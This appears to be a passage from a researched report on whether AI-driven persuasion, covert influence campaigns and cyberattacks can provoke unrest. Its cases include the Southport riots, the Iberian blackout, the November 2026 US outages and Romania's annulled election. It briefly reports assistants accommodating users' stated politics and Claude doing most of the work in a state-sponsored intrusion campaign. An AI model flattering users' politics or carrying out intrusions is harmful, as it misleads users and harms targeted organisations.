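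One difficulty is that experiments usually present only one side. In a real campaign, a voter who hears one chatbot's case for a policy will also hear friends, journalists and perhaps a rival chatbot argue against it. Olejnik expects every side in an election to use these tools, in which case some of their effects would cancel out.

Rival chatbots could push the left and the right further apart without changing average opinion. Most of the experiments provide little evidence about this danger. Velez and colleagues had their assistant argue against each person's view, which tends to bring people closer together, and Lin's chatbots had less effect on a candidate's supporters than on voters who opposed the candidate.

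An AI assistant that agrees with everyone might increase political division. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. OpenAI's model consistently accommodated the user's politics, while Google's Gemma almost always declined to take a position. The audit did not test whether such agreement made real users more extreme.

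Another difference is that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, whereas a covert operator hides both the use of AI and the motive. Hiding the use of AI may not matter much, since Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI. Hiding the motive probably matters more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. A persona that people knew was working for a foreign government would presumably do worse still.

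It is hardest to establish whether changing people's views would lead them to take risky action. Researchers would be unlikely to get permission to have a chatbot persuade people to riot, but they have run experiments on lawful protest without AI. The economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed university students in Hong Kong before a pro-democracy march in 2016, and told a randomly chosen group how many other students planned to go. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to march, apparently because they felt less needed.

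In Granovetter's model, people become more likely to join a protest as more others join. The experiment found the opposite for a peaceful annual march, which counts against the theory that fake supporters could draw a crowd. An operator who filled a protest group with imaginary participants could instead persuade some of the real ones to stay at home. The result may not carry over to riots, where numbers protect people from arrest.

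## Natural experiments linking social media to protest and violence

The researchers in Hong Kong could randomly choose who was told one fact about turnout, but nobody can randomly give a social network to some cities and withhold it from others. A natural experiment instead uses an accident that works almost like random assignment, such as a hill that blocks a radio signal to one of two otherwise similar villages. Such a study can measure real protests and killings, but its results are reliable only if the accident has no connection to unrest except through its effect on who has access.

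### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Russians protested in many cities on 10 and 11 December 2011, the first weekend after fraudulent parliamentary elections. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) asked whether VK, the country's most popular social network, had contributed to the protests. Comparing cities with many and few VK users would not answer this, because a young, educated city might have both more users and more protests even if VK had no effect.

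The natural experiment relies on when Pavel Durov, founder of the social network VK, attended university. He launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, invited students through a university forum and approved each account himself. Friends and relatives in those students' home towns then joined early, and VK kept a lead there for years. Towns that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's time therefore had more VK users in 2011. The number of students a town sent a few years earlier or later made no such difference. Almost every town sent fewer than 40 students in each period, few enough for the numbers to vary largely by chance.

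The method divides one effect by another:

effect of VK on protest = effect of Durov-era students on protest ÷ effect of Durov-era students on VK use

Across 625 cities, those with 10 percent more Durov-era students had about 1.4 percent more VK users and were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a protest. That works out to about 4.3 percentage points for a 10 percent increase in users (0.6 ÷ 1.4 × 10). The same increase raised the number of protesters by about 18 percent. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before the network existed, which makes it less likely that cities with more users were already more prone to protest.

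The original estimates were slightly higher, at 4.6 points and 19 percent. *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) reported that the original calculations used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. Those calculations adjusted for each city's straight-line distance to Moscow and to St Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost interchangeable, and the link between Durov-era students and VK use nearly disappeared. Because the method divides by the size of that link, it could then produce almost any estimate.

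They solved this by using driving distances. The choice is reasonable, and keeping only one of the straight-line distances gives similar results, but they chose driving distances after seeing the problem. The range of plausible effects is also wide, from 1.6 to 11.6 points, while a simple comparison of cities gives about 0.5 points. The gap may exist because VK spread fastest in places that were otherwise less inclined to protest, or because the method exaggerates the effect.

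Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that VK mainly helped already unhappy people organise. It does not seem to have turned people against the government, since support for the ruling party was higher where more people used VK, although some of the voting results became borderline after the correction. The effect on protest was larger in big cities and smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook, even though news of the fraud circulated on both.

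This finding supports the view that people can be mobilised without changing their beliefs. It is weaker evidence about foreign campaigns, because the study compares cities where more people used a social network with cities where fewer did. An operator who opens fake accounts on a site that everyone already uses does not give protesters a new way to organise.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

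Müller and Schwarz (2020), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied violence against refugees in Germany, where more than a million asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016. They measured anti-refugee sentiment from posts on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party. In simplified form, their model is

attacks in a town in a given week = b × (refugee posts that week × Facebook use in the town) + town baseline + week baseline

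The baselines serve the same purpose as in the cross-country model of protests. Müller and Schwarz found that b was positive, meaning that when anti-refugee posts increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook.

Towns with heavy Facebook use might react more strongly to the news for some other reason, so the researchers looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet failed. The pattern weakened in those weeks even though television and newspapers carried on, which suggests that the news alone was not responsible. In a 2019 draft of the paper, they wrote that outages "fully undo the correlation", which is stronger wording than in the 2020 abstract. The draft also reports that the pattern was weaker when other big stories distracted people, and absent for posts that had nothing to do with refugees.

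An early version of the study covered 3,335 attacks over two years, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018). There were few attacks per town and week, and internet outages are rare, so the most important comparison depends on a small part of the data. A local outage also stops people from messaging each other, so it could prevent an attack by disrupting the plan without making anyone less hateful.

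A second study, *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022), examined Germany's NetzDG, a law passed in 2017 that required large platforms to remove illegal content quickly. It found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the studies are not fully independent, but they reached the same conclusion using different methods. Facebook probably contributed to some of the violence. The posts came from a domestic party writing openly under its own name, and the attacks, though terrible for the victims, did not threaten the German state.

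### Hate radio in Rwanda

The strongest evidence that media can cause mass violence comes from radio. Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which had close ties to the extremists, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and assured listeners that nobody would punish Hutus for killing them.

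In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the irregular way Rwanda's hills block FM signals to estimate how the radio station RTLM affected participation in the genocide. He calculated how much of each village could receive RTLM and compared this with the number of villagers later prosecuted for genocide crimes. A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised participation by 12 to 13 percent. Reception of the other national station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no difference, so the cause was probably RTLM's content rather than radio itself.

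Militia violence also rose in villages that could not hear RTLM if villages within ten kilometres could. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 22,000 militia members to the station, about 16,000 of them indirectly through this effect on nearby villages. In interviews with more than 200 perpetrators, most said radio was not their main reason for taking part. The interviews suggest that radio spread violence indirectly by emboldening some local hardliners, who then went from place to place recruiting other men in person.

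In total, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or roughly 10 percent of those prosecuted. This is a very large effect for one radio station, but his estimate also implies that about 90 percent would have taken part without it. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure because they don't record how many people each defendant killed.

The political scientist Scott Straus, who conducted the interviews, argued that the broadcasts mattered only because of the wider violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's cannot disprove this. The genocide was under way across the country, so there is no comparison with the same broadcasts in peacetime.

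The state's role further limits the comparison with a covert campaign. Officials helped organise the militias, government ministers spoke on RTLM, and the promise that killers would go free was believable because the government backed it. People running fake accounts can urge others to attack their neighbours, but they can't stop the police from intervening.

### The riots after the Southport killings

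On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. The law restricted what police could reveal about the suspect. Within hours, users on X named him as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. The name was false, and the suspect was born in Cardiff.

Channel3Now, a website that looked like an American television channel's, published the name, and the Russian state broadcaster RT repeated it. The influencer Andrew Tate told his millions of followers that the attacker was an illegal migrant. X listed the name as a trending topic. By the next afternoon, ISD had counted more than 30,000 mentions on X from over 18,000 accounts.

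That evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport. Disorder continued for more than a week in England and Northern Ireland, Eastern Eye reported in *Watchdog slams police for handling of anti immigration riots*. By press counts, it reached about 27 towns and cities. Rioters attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. More than 300 police officers were injured, and 54 of them needed hospital treatment.

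The false name probably helped start the riots, but it does not explain why they went on. Police said on 30 July that it was wrong, and a judge allowed the press to name the real suspect on 1 August. Some of the worst violence came after the truth was public, including on 4 August, when rioters tried to burn a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham with people inside. Many rioters were presumably angry about immigration regardless of who the killer was.

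During the riots, the prime minister's office said that state actors might be amplifying false claims. Reporters who investigated Channel3Now found a commercial operation with staff in several countries and no evidence that Russia controlled it. In May 2025 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published the second part of its review, summarised in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*. The review found no conclusive evidence that any group or network had deliberately planned and coordinated the disorder. Most of those who took part lived locally, and the summary does not mention foreign states.

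But the inspectorate was examining the police, so it might not have uncovered a foreign operation. Its account of the domestic causes also changed. In January 2025, HMICFRS's *Terms of reference for a rapid review* blamed far-right groups for spreading falsehoods and mobilising demonstrators. The inspectorate later attributed the incitement mostly to disaffected individuals, influencers and groups, and found that most of it had little to do with ideology.

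Police reinforcements and fast trials seem to have done most to restore order. The response took about 40,000 extra officer shifts in ten days and led to more than 1,500 arrests, according to About Manchester's *Parliament committee finds no evidence of two tier policing*. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector, said the swift sentences "undoubtedly had a deterrent effect". This is plausible, although there is no slower response to compare it with.

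On 4 August, Elon Musk, the owner of X, wrote that "civil war is inevitable". A list of dozens of immigration lawyers' offices and advice centres circulated on Telegram as targets for the evening of 7 August. Thousands of counter-protesters came out to defend them, police were waiting, and few rioters appeared. During the riots, police lost control of some streets for several hours, but the government did not lose its authority over any town.

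### AI-made content in 2024 and 2025

The rumour that did so much damage in Southport was one line of text that anyone could have typed. AI-made pictures also circulated that week, including one of knife-waving men outside Parliament, but there is no good evidence that they brought people onto the streets. In 2025 a committee of MPs warned that generative AI "could make the next misinformation crisis even more dangerous" (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation*, 2026), but the riots are weak evidence for that forecast.

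In a later case, in Nepal, AI-made content clearly came before violence. In the days before protests broke out in September 2025, a group of young Nepalis used chatbots and AI video tools to make dozens of clips about corruption and politicians' wealthy children, and posted them on TikTok. Meanwhile, the government banned 26 social media platforms. On 8 September police shot dead at least 19 protesters. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

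AI probably played only a small part in this. Similar complaints were already spreading with ordinary photographs, and the ban and the shootings gave people much stronger reasons to protest. The clips' makers were also Nepalis with grievances against their own leaders. But the case shows that online protest can bring down an elected government within two days. Nepal did not break up, because the army stayed united, took over security and helped arrange an interim government within the week.

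### How averages can hide a violent minority

The Twitter study of 2016 could have missed a violent minority about as small as the one in the British riots. If ten times as many people took part in those riots as police arrested, there were about 15,000 rioters, or one in every 4,500 residents.

A change in average attitudes too small for a survey to detect could add many more rioters. Suppose that willingness to riot follows a bell curve, and that only the most willing 15,000 of Britain's 68 million people would join in. Those people would be at least about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. If everyone became 0.1 standard deviations more willing, the number above that threshold would rise to about 22,000. A shift of 0.2 would raise it to about 31,000. On most of its measures, the Twitter study could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, so a finding of no average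 effect does not exclude a large increase in potential rioters.

The calculation is only illustrative. Nobody has measured willingness to riot in this way, and a foreign campaign that reached a tenth of the population could not shift everyone. In the threshold model, potential rioters decide whether to act based on how many others they see rioting.

The natural experiments give better grounds for concern because they record violence. But VK was an entire social network, the AfD was a national party, and RTLM spoke for a government. Most of the exposed foreign campaigns had far smaller audiences and far less authority. A covert operator could more easily imitate Channel3Now, which needed only a false story after a killing had shocked the country. Even with AI to write the story, the operator would have to wait for such a killing and hope that people with large followings repeated the story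 before police corrected it.

Even a successful rumour of this kind would fall far short of breaking up a state. The British riots lasted little more than a week, and most of the rioters went home at night. None tried to govern the places where they rioted, and the police and local councils kept taking orders from the government.

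## Whether cutting off power, fuel or networks causes disorder

A cyberattack that stops electricity, fuel or banking could cause disorder without persuading anyone of anything. People might loot and hoard, or turn against the government for failing to protect them. But very few attacks have disrupted daily life for large numbers of people, so much of the evidence comes from accidental failures. In these, people often went hours without knowing the cause, and some suspected an attack.

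### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

In December 2015, hackers broke into three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to an analysis by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing warnings. More people than that probably lost power, since a customer is usually a household or business. The outage lasted up to six hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* (2015) describes it as the first confirmed cyber operation to take down energy infrastructure.

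The hackers, whom Ukrainian officials linked to Russia's security services, also flooded the companies' phone lines so that customers could not report the outage. They may have meant to add to the confusion, but there is no sign that the tactic led to unrest. Engineers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand.

A six-hour power cut is a weak test of whether losing electricity causes disorder. Ukrainians were also in the second year of a war with Russian-backed forces, so they already had an enemy to blame.

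### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

An attack on the Colonial Pipeline affected many more people. The pipeline runs from Houston to New York Harbor and carried about 45 percent of the petrol and diesel used on the American East Coast. Its operator shut it down on 7 May 2021 because of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company paid the criminals, began restarting the pipeline on 12 May and had it fully running again eight days after the shutdown.

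Drivers made the shortage much worse. Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan (2021) reported that more than 1,000 petrol stations had run dry by the fifth day, which analysts blamed mainly on panic buying. About half or more of the stations in North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia ran out, according to S&P Global (2021). The Well News' *How Consumers Created A Pop-Up Gas Crisis* puts the total at more than 12,000 empty stations by the end of the week. Yet an analyst told the American public broadcaster PBS that the country had 26 or 27 days' supply before the shutdown.

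Drivers can empty the pumps even if nobody drives further than usual. As a rough calculation, suppose the average car has a 15-gallon tank, is half full and uses 1.5 gallons a day. If every driver fills up on the same day, they buy 7.5 gallons per car, or five days' normal consumption. Filling up early is sensible for anyone who expects the neighbours to empty the pumps. As in Granovetter's threshold model, each person's decision depends on how many others have already acted.

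An influence operation could exploit people's tendency to hoard fuel, for instance by spreading pictures of queues. When the Colonial Pipeline shut down in 2021, federal and state leaders asked people not to hoard, but drivers kept filling up. *Ransom paid, fuel is flowing—but the Colonial Pipeline mess will linger* (Bussewitz and Tucker, 2021) described long queues even after fuel was flowing again.

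However, the queues did not become a revolt. People mostly waited in line for petrol, and President Joe Biden blamed criminals living in Russia, adding that he did not believe its government was involved. The attack changed what millions of people did that week, which is more than most influence operations have achieved, but buying too much petrol is far less serious than challenging the state.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

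At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The outage affected more than 50 million people (González del Pozo, 2025, *Social profiles and response patterns during the 2025 Iberian Peninsula power outage*). Trains stopped between stations, planes stayed on the ground, and card payments and mobile phones failed. Most people had power again by the next morning.

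The grid operator soon ruled out a cyberattack, but a Spanish court opened an inquiry the next day into whether one had occurred, according to an analysis by FAU (2025), a German university. The Spanish government's investigation later found no evidence of an attack and blamed a voltage surge that the system had failed to control. For a day or so, people had some reason to wonder whether the outage was deliberate.

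Reporters gave different accounts of the mood during the blackout. RTÉ's *No power, no phone, no transport* (2025) described panicked customers trying to withdraw cash in Madrid, and crowds stranded without phones. An Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025) found squares in Barcelona full of people sunbathing, reading and playing chess. Both accounts are probably accurate, since people in a large city can react differently to the same event. Alicante Today reported five deaths linked to the blackout, and supermarket queues that some retailers thought were longer than during the pandemic, but minimal looting, even after dark.

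Spain's interior ministry declared a national emergency and sent out 30,000 police officers, according to Power Technology (2025). Deutscher Präventionstag's *Spain and Portugal power cut* (2025) credits both the official response and the public with preventing a crisis. Their effects are hard to separate because nobody knows how people would have behaved without the police. The mild weather and the short duration of the outage also helped.

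### New York in 1977

New York's 1977 blackout is the best-known case of a power cut leading to widespread disorder. The city lost power for about 25 hours from the evening of 13 July, during a heatwave. Looters and rioters damaged 1,616 shops, there were more than 1,000 fires, and police arrested 3,776 people, according to Clio's *Brooklyn in the 1977 Blackout*. If ten people took part for every one arrested, roughly one New Yorker in 190 joined in. The same assumption gives about one Briton in 4,500 for the riots after the Southport killings.

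The blackout gave people the opportunity to loot, but where they did so seems to have depended on other conditions. New York had nearly gone bankrupt and had cut public services while unemployment was rising. According to the NYC Municipal Archives (2017), Bushwick, one of the worst-hit parts of Brooklyn, had already had 4,000 fires by 1975, and landlords probably started about 900 of them for money. Wohlenberg (1982), in *Geography of Civility Revisited*, compared parts of the city and found that the number of poor residents accounted for half the variation in the number of looted shops. This is a strong pattern, but areas with more poor residents may simply have had more people and more shops.

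New York's other blackouts support the same explanation. The one in November 1965 brought neighbours together, according to EBSCO's *New York City blackout of 1977*, and there was little looting when the city lost power in hot weather in August 2003. Darkness and heat therefore can't explain the disorder of 1977 by themselves. An attacker who wanted to repeat it would need to find or wait for a city already in the condition New York was in then.

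Even in the 1977 New York blackout, the disorder was mostly theft and arson, and it subsided within about a day. The looters made no political demands, and the police and fire service were overwhelmed but kept taking orders from the city.

### The American outages of November 2026

A series of failures in November 2026 tested how Americans would react to what looked like a coordinated attack. Microsoft's email and office services failed first. On 13 November a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. Customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble moving money on 16 November, and Apple services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down the next day.

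The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, JPMorgan a software bug and Apple an internal update. The FAA blamed a contractor upgrading a router in Arkansas. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

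Many people, including politicians in both parties, were unconvinced. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unconnected, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was unclear whether "malignant activity" was involved. Some of the blame fell on the government rather than on a foreign enemy. Some of President Trump's own allies complained that his administration had responded haltingly, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories* (2026).

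*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the monitoring firm PeakMetrics attributed about 30 percent of conspiracy posts on several of the outages to suspected bots. But bots are also common in ordinary discussion. In the one case with a published comparison, a failure at the software company Workday, suspected bots wrote 34 percent of the conspiracy posts and 27 percent of the other posts. PeakMetrics saw some foreign influence but could not say how many of the bots belonged to foreign governments.

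The lack of a clear explanation probably did more to help the rumours. Speculative posts about Microsoft nearly tripled on the second day, once the outage had lasted more than 12 hours without one. TikTok users predicted a 90-day national blackout beginning on 17 November. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, reports that one widely shared video used altered footage to make Trump appear to announce the blackout, and that the account that posted it was also promoting cryptocurrency. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski told Watford that the average conspiracy theory "dies on the vine" and that viral posts do not show a wider change in belief.

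The clearest change in behaviour was stockpiling. By 15 November, 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out. A financial analyst quoted in CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages* blamed the outages and apocalyptic posts on social media. But Lichtenberg (2026) found in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* that the buying had begun more than two weeks before Microsoft's failure. In late October there had been an urgent American alert about flawed software, a British campaign advising families to store three days of food and water, and reports that the Pentagon wanted its bases to be able to run for 90 days on their own. The outages probably added to a fear that official warnings had helped to create.

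Americans complained, joked and stocked up on supplies, and there were no reports of riots. People who store rice and batteries may trust the government less than before, but they are also less likely to be desperate in the next emergency.

### Whether an attack unites or divides the public

Foreign attacks often raise support for a country's leaders for a time, because people put their differences aside and look for protection. Political scientists call this the rally-round-the-flag effect. A cyberattack may not produce it, since the culprit is often uncertain and people may blame their government for not preventing the attack.

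The researchers Michael Gross, Daphna Canetti, Ryan Shandler and colleagues have tested how people react to cyberattacks by showing them simulated news reports. In early experiments, Gross, Canetti and others found that reports of a major cyberattack made viewers anxious, and that cyberterrorism affected confidence in the government's ability to prevent further attacks about as much as conventional terrorism did.

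In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) studied what people wanted done after an attack. In their main experiment, they showed 1,848 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel professionally made clips about an attack on a railway. The clips, assigned at random, showed either a cyberattack or a conventional attack, and in some versions people died.

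Support for military retaliation was equally high after deadly cyberattacks and deadly conventional attacks. When nobody died, support was substantially lower after a cyberattack than after a conventional one. Anger explained the wish to retaliate, but anxiety and a sense of threat did not. A frightened public may therefore do very little, which fits how most people behaved in the blackouts.

Other research cited by Shandler and colleagues suggests that support for retaliation depends heavily on attribution. Jardine and Porter (2020) found that uncertainty about who was responsible severely reduced this support. Kreps and Das (2017) found that agreement between the two American parties on who was responsible could offset some of that loss. In another study, Shandler found that people in three countries largely agreed on what counts as cyberterrorism, although researchers usually expect the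 public to split when political leaders do.

These experiments measured reactions to a short film about a fictional event. The best evidence from a real attack comes from Düsseldorf, Germany, where ransomware disabled 30 servers at the university hospital in September 2020. The hospital had to transfer a 78-year-old woman who needed emergency surgery, and she died soon afterwards, though prosecutors later decided they could not prove the delay had killed her.

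About three weeks after the attack, researchers surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state, as they describe in an article for CFR. People with more exposure to the incident had less confidence that the government could protect them from future attacks. Anger raised confidence, presumably because angry people looked to the government to act, but dread lowered it by more.

The result is evidence against a simple rally effect, but exposure to the attack was not random. People who followed the attack closely may have trusted the government less to begin with. Confidence in cyber defence is also a narrow kind of trust, since someone can doubt that the authorities can stop hackers and still pay taxes, vote and obey the police.

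Shandler and two colleagues make a much larger claim in an article for IGCC, a University of California research institute. Based on studies of some 10,000 people in four countries, they argue that cyberattacks can weaken social cohesion and encourage "violent and isolationist worldviews". But violent views don't necessarily threaten order at home, because a public that is angry at a foreign attacker and wants to bomb it may be more united than before.

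A deadly attack that investigators can trace would probably unite the public and might bring military retaliation. An attack that kills nobody and has no clear culprit is more likely to turn people against their own government, but the reaction is weaker, and so far it has mostly been complaints and hoarding.

### What AI has changed for attackers and defenders

AI has reduced the human work needed to attempt a break-in. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people made a few important decisions. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and the model's reports sometimes included passwords that did not work.

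That campaign was espionage, which requires the intruder to go unnoticed. Shutting down a power grid also requires, among other things, knowledge of the particular equipment and a way to prevent engineers from restarting the grid by hand, as they did in Ukraine. The campaign is good evidence that AI can carry out much of an intrusion, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could keep a city without power.

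Researchers also used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, the US agency CISA told organisations to fix them immediately. According to SC Media UK, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

Defensive measures caused some of the disruption. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their own sites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that fixes made after the PHP alert had caused the NSA's outage in November, because some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Experts quoted in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) blamed most of that month's failures on attempts to fix flaws found by AI. This claim may be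 too strong, since Microsoft had begun installing its faulty fix over the summer, well before the PHP alert.

It is not clear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Google has reported that criminals use AI to study newly published fixes, identify the flaws they repair and attack anyone who has not yet installed them. Defenders therefore have less time to test a fix and must choose between staying exposed and risking an outage caused by the fix itself. As a result, Americans may see more short failures, with or without a foreign attack, and may find it harder to tell attacks from accidents.

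### Outages that last for weeks

Most of the failures above ended within a day or so, and the Colonial shutdown lasted eight days. Nobody has documented a cyberattack that set off large riots, left a whole region of a large country without power for weeks, or made a government lose control of any territory. Nobody knows, either, how people would behave if an attacker cut off power, payments and phones together while AI personas spread false instructions to those who still had a connection. Food, water and medicine would start to run short, and people's calm during a spring afternoon in Barcelona is weak evidence of how they would react to shortages.

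Natural disasters offer some evidence about whether long outages cause disorder. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some residents of the American territory waited about 11 months for electricity. A study commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths. There was some looting, but public authority did not break down, even though the official response was slow and widely criticised. Aid from the mainland helped, but a country-wide attack might leave no unaffected region to send it.

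The political consequences came later. In July 2019 somebody leaked a group chat in which the governor, Ricardo Rosselló, and his circle insulted opponents and joked about the hurricane's dead. Hundreds of thousands of people marched. Rosselló resigned within two weeks, and his successor took office under the island's constitution. Corruption arrests that month had added to the anger, and people who had lived through months without electricity had good reason to care about the messages. There is no evidence of foreign involvement in the leak, but a foreign power could steal and publish messages like these.

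## What suspicion of interference does to trust and elections

Most of the American outages of November 2026 had ordinary causes, but many people suspected an attack. A suspected influence campaign can also change how voters, courts and politicians behave, even if it persuaded no one. In the most drastic example, Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election in December 2024.

### The annulled Romanian election

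Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom polls had put in single digits, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Elena Lasconi, a centrist reformer, came second and was due to face him in a runoff on 8 December.

On 28 November the Supreme Council of National Defence said it had seen signs of cyberattacks, and that TikTok had given one candidate massive exposure without labelling his videos as election material. The Constitutional Court still confirmed the result on 2 December, after a recount. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence behind the council's statement. The intelligence described about 25,000 paid TikTok accounts working for Georgescu, and more than 100 influencers with over 8 million followers between them, according to PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential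 Election*. OSW (2024), a Polish research centre, reported that the intelligence services suspected a "state actor" because of the campaign's reach and coordination, and hinted at Russia without naming it.

On 6 December the court reversed itself and annulled the whole election. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the reasons. Georgescu's videos lacked the labels that Romanian law requires, platforms' algorithms had promoted them aggressively, and the intelligence files contradicted his claim to have spent nothing. The Romanian court also cited manipulative use of AI. But paid accounts, influencers and a recommendation algorithm can produce this kind of exposure without generative AI, so the case is weak evidence about what AI adds.

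The European judges rejected Georgescu's complaint without deciding whether the annulment was justified. The right to free elections that he relied on covers elections to a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of the legislature.

### Who paid for the TikTok campaign

According to the declassified files, Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who owned an IT company, spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok. Later that December, the news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, but many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The party said it had paid for messages encouraging people to vote and had not meant to help Georgescu.

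Neither payment is evidence of Russian involvement. Gabriel Elefteriu, deputy director of the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, said the files offered "no concrete evidence" of Russian interference, according to Brussels Signal (2025). In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general alleged that a Russian online campaign in Georgescu's favour had been run partly through companies linked to Russia. Georgescu denies wrongdoing.

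Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, added to the confusion in November 2026. He said that the court had not annulled the election because of Russian interference, then clarified within hours that Russia had still tried to manipulate it (Elbers, *2024*, 2026). He was right about the legal grounds, which were hidden promotion, missing labels and undeclared money, but many Romanians had understood the ruling as a response to Russia. Dan has also suggested that he may not publish a separate report on the annulment. Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) observes that, without clear evidence, each camp has found its own explanation.

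### Whether the annulment protected the vote

The best argument for the annulment is that a candidate who hides his funding gains an unfair advantage, and a court can hardly undo that advantage once he is president. The US State Department welcomed the ruling at the time, according to JURIST's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential elections amid Russian interference claims* (2024).

The hidden campaign could plausibly have changed who reached the runoff. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, roughly 350,000 more than the candidate in third place. If the people the campaign won over would otherwise not have voted, it needed to supply about one in six of his votes to get him into the runoff. The Twitter study of 2016 found little effect on opinions of two very famous Americans, whereas many Romanians may have first heard of Georgescu on TikTok. But nobody has measured the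 campaign's effect, and Georgescu also appealed to voters who were angry with the established parties.

Lasconi opposed Georgescu but is among the critics of the annulment. *Elena Lasconi, atac la Nicușor Dan* (Coșlea, 2026) reports that she still condemned the ruling two years later.

The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises European governments, set out general standards without judging the Romanian ruling itself. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) says that courts need the power to annul elections but should use it only in very exceptional circumstances, because voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. The commission also noted that the problem in Romania arose in the campaign rather than in the voting. Austria's constitutional court, by contrast, annulled a presidential runoff in 2016 over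 leaked early results and the counting of postal votes. Courts can check who opened postal votes and when, but they have no comparable way to establish why people voted for Georgescu.

The annulment also brought people onto the streets, though the state kept control throughout. Tens of thousands protested in Bucharest in January 2025, and crowds clashed with police in March, when election officials barred Georgescu from the rerun. Prosecutors allege that Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader, set out for Bucharest with armed men in the days after the annulment to provoke violence. They also allege that Georgescu was complicit, which he denies.

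Support for the far right did not fall after the annulment. Georgescu and George Simion, who leads the far-right party AUR, together won about 37 percent in the annulled first round. Simion alone won 41 percent in the first round of the rerun in May 2025. Dan then beat him in the runoff by 53.6 percent to 46.4. Turnout was about 65 percent, up from 52 percent in the annulled round, so the ruling evidently did not discourage Romanians from voting.

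Simion also asked the court to annul the election he lost, "for the very same reasons", accusing France and Moldova of interfering. The judges unanimously refused. In November 2026 AUR presented a report of more than 400 pages attacking the annulment of the 2024 election, according to *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (Rachieru, 2026).

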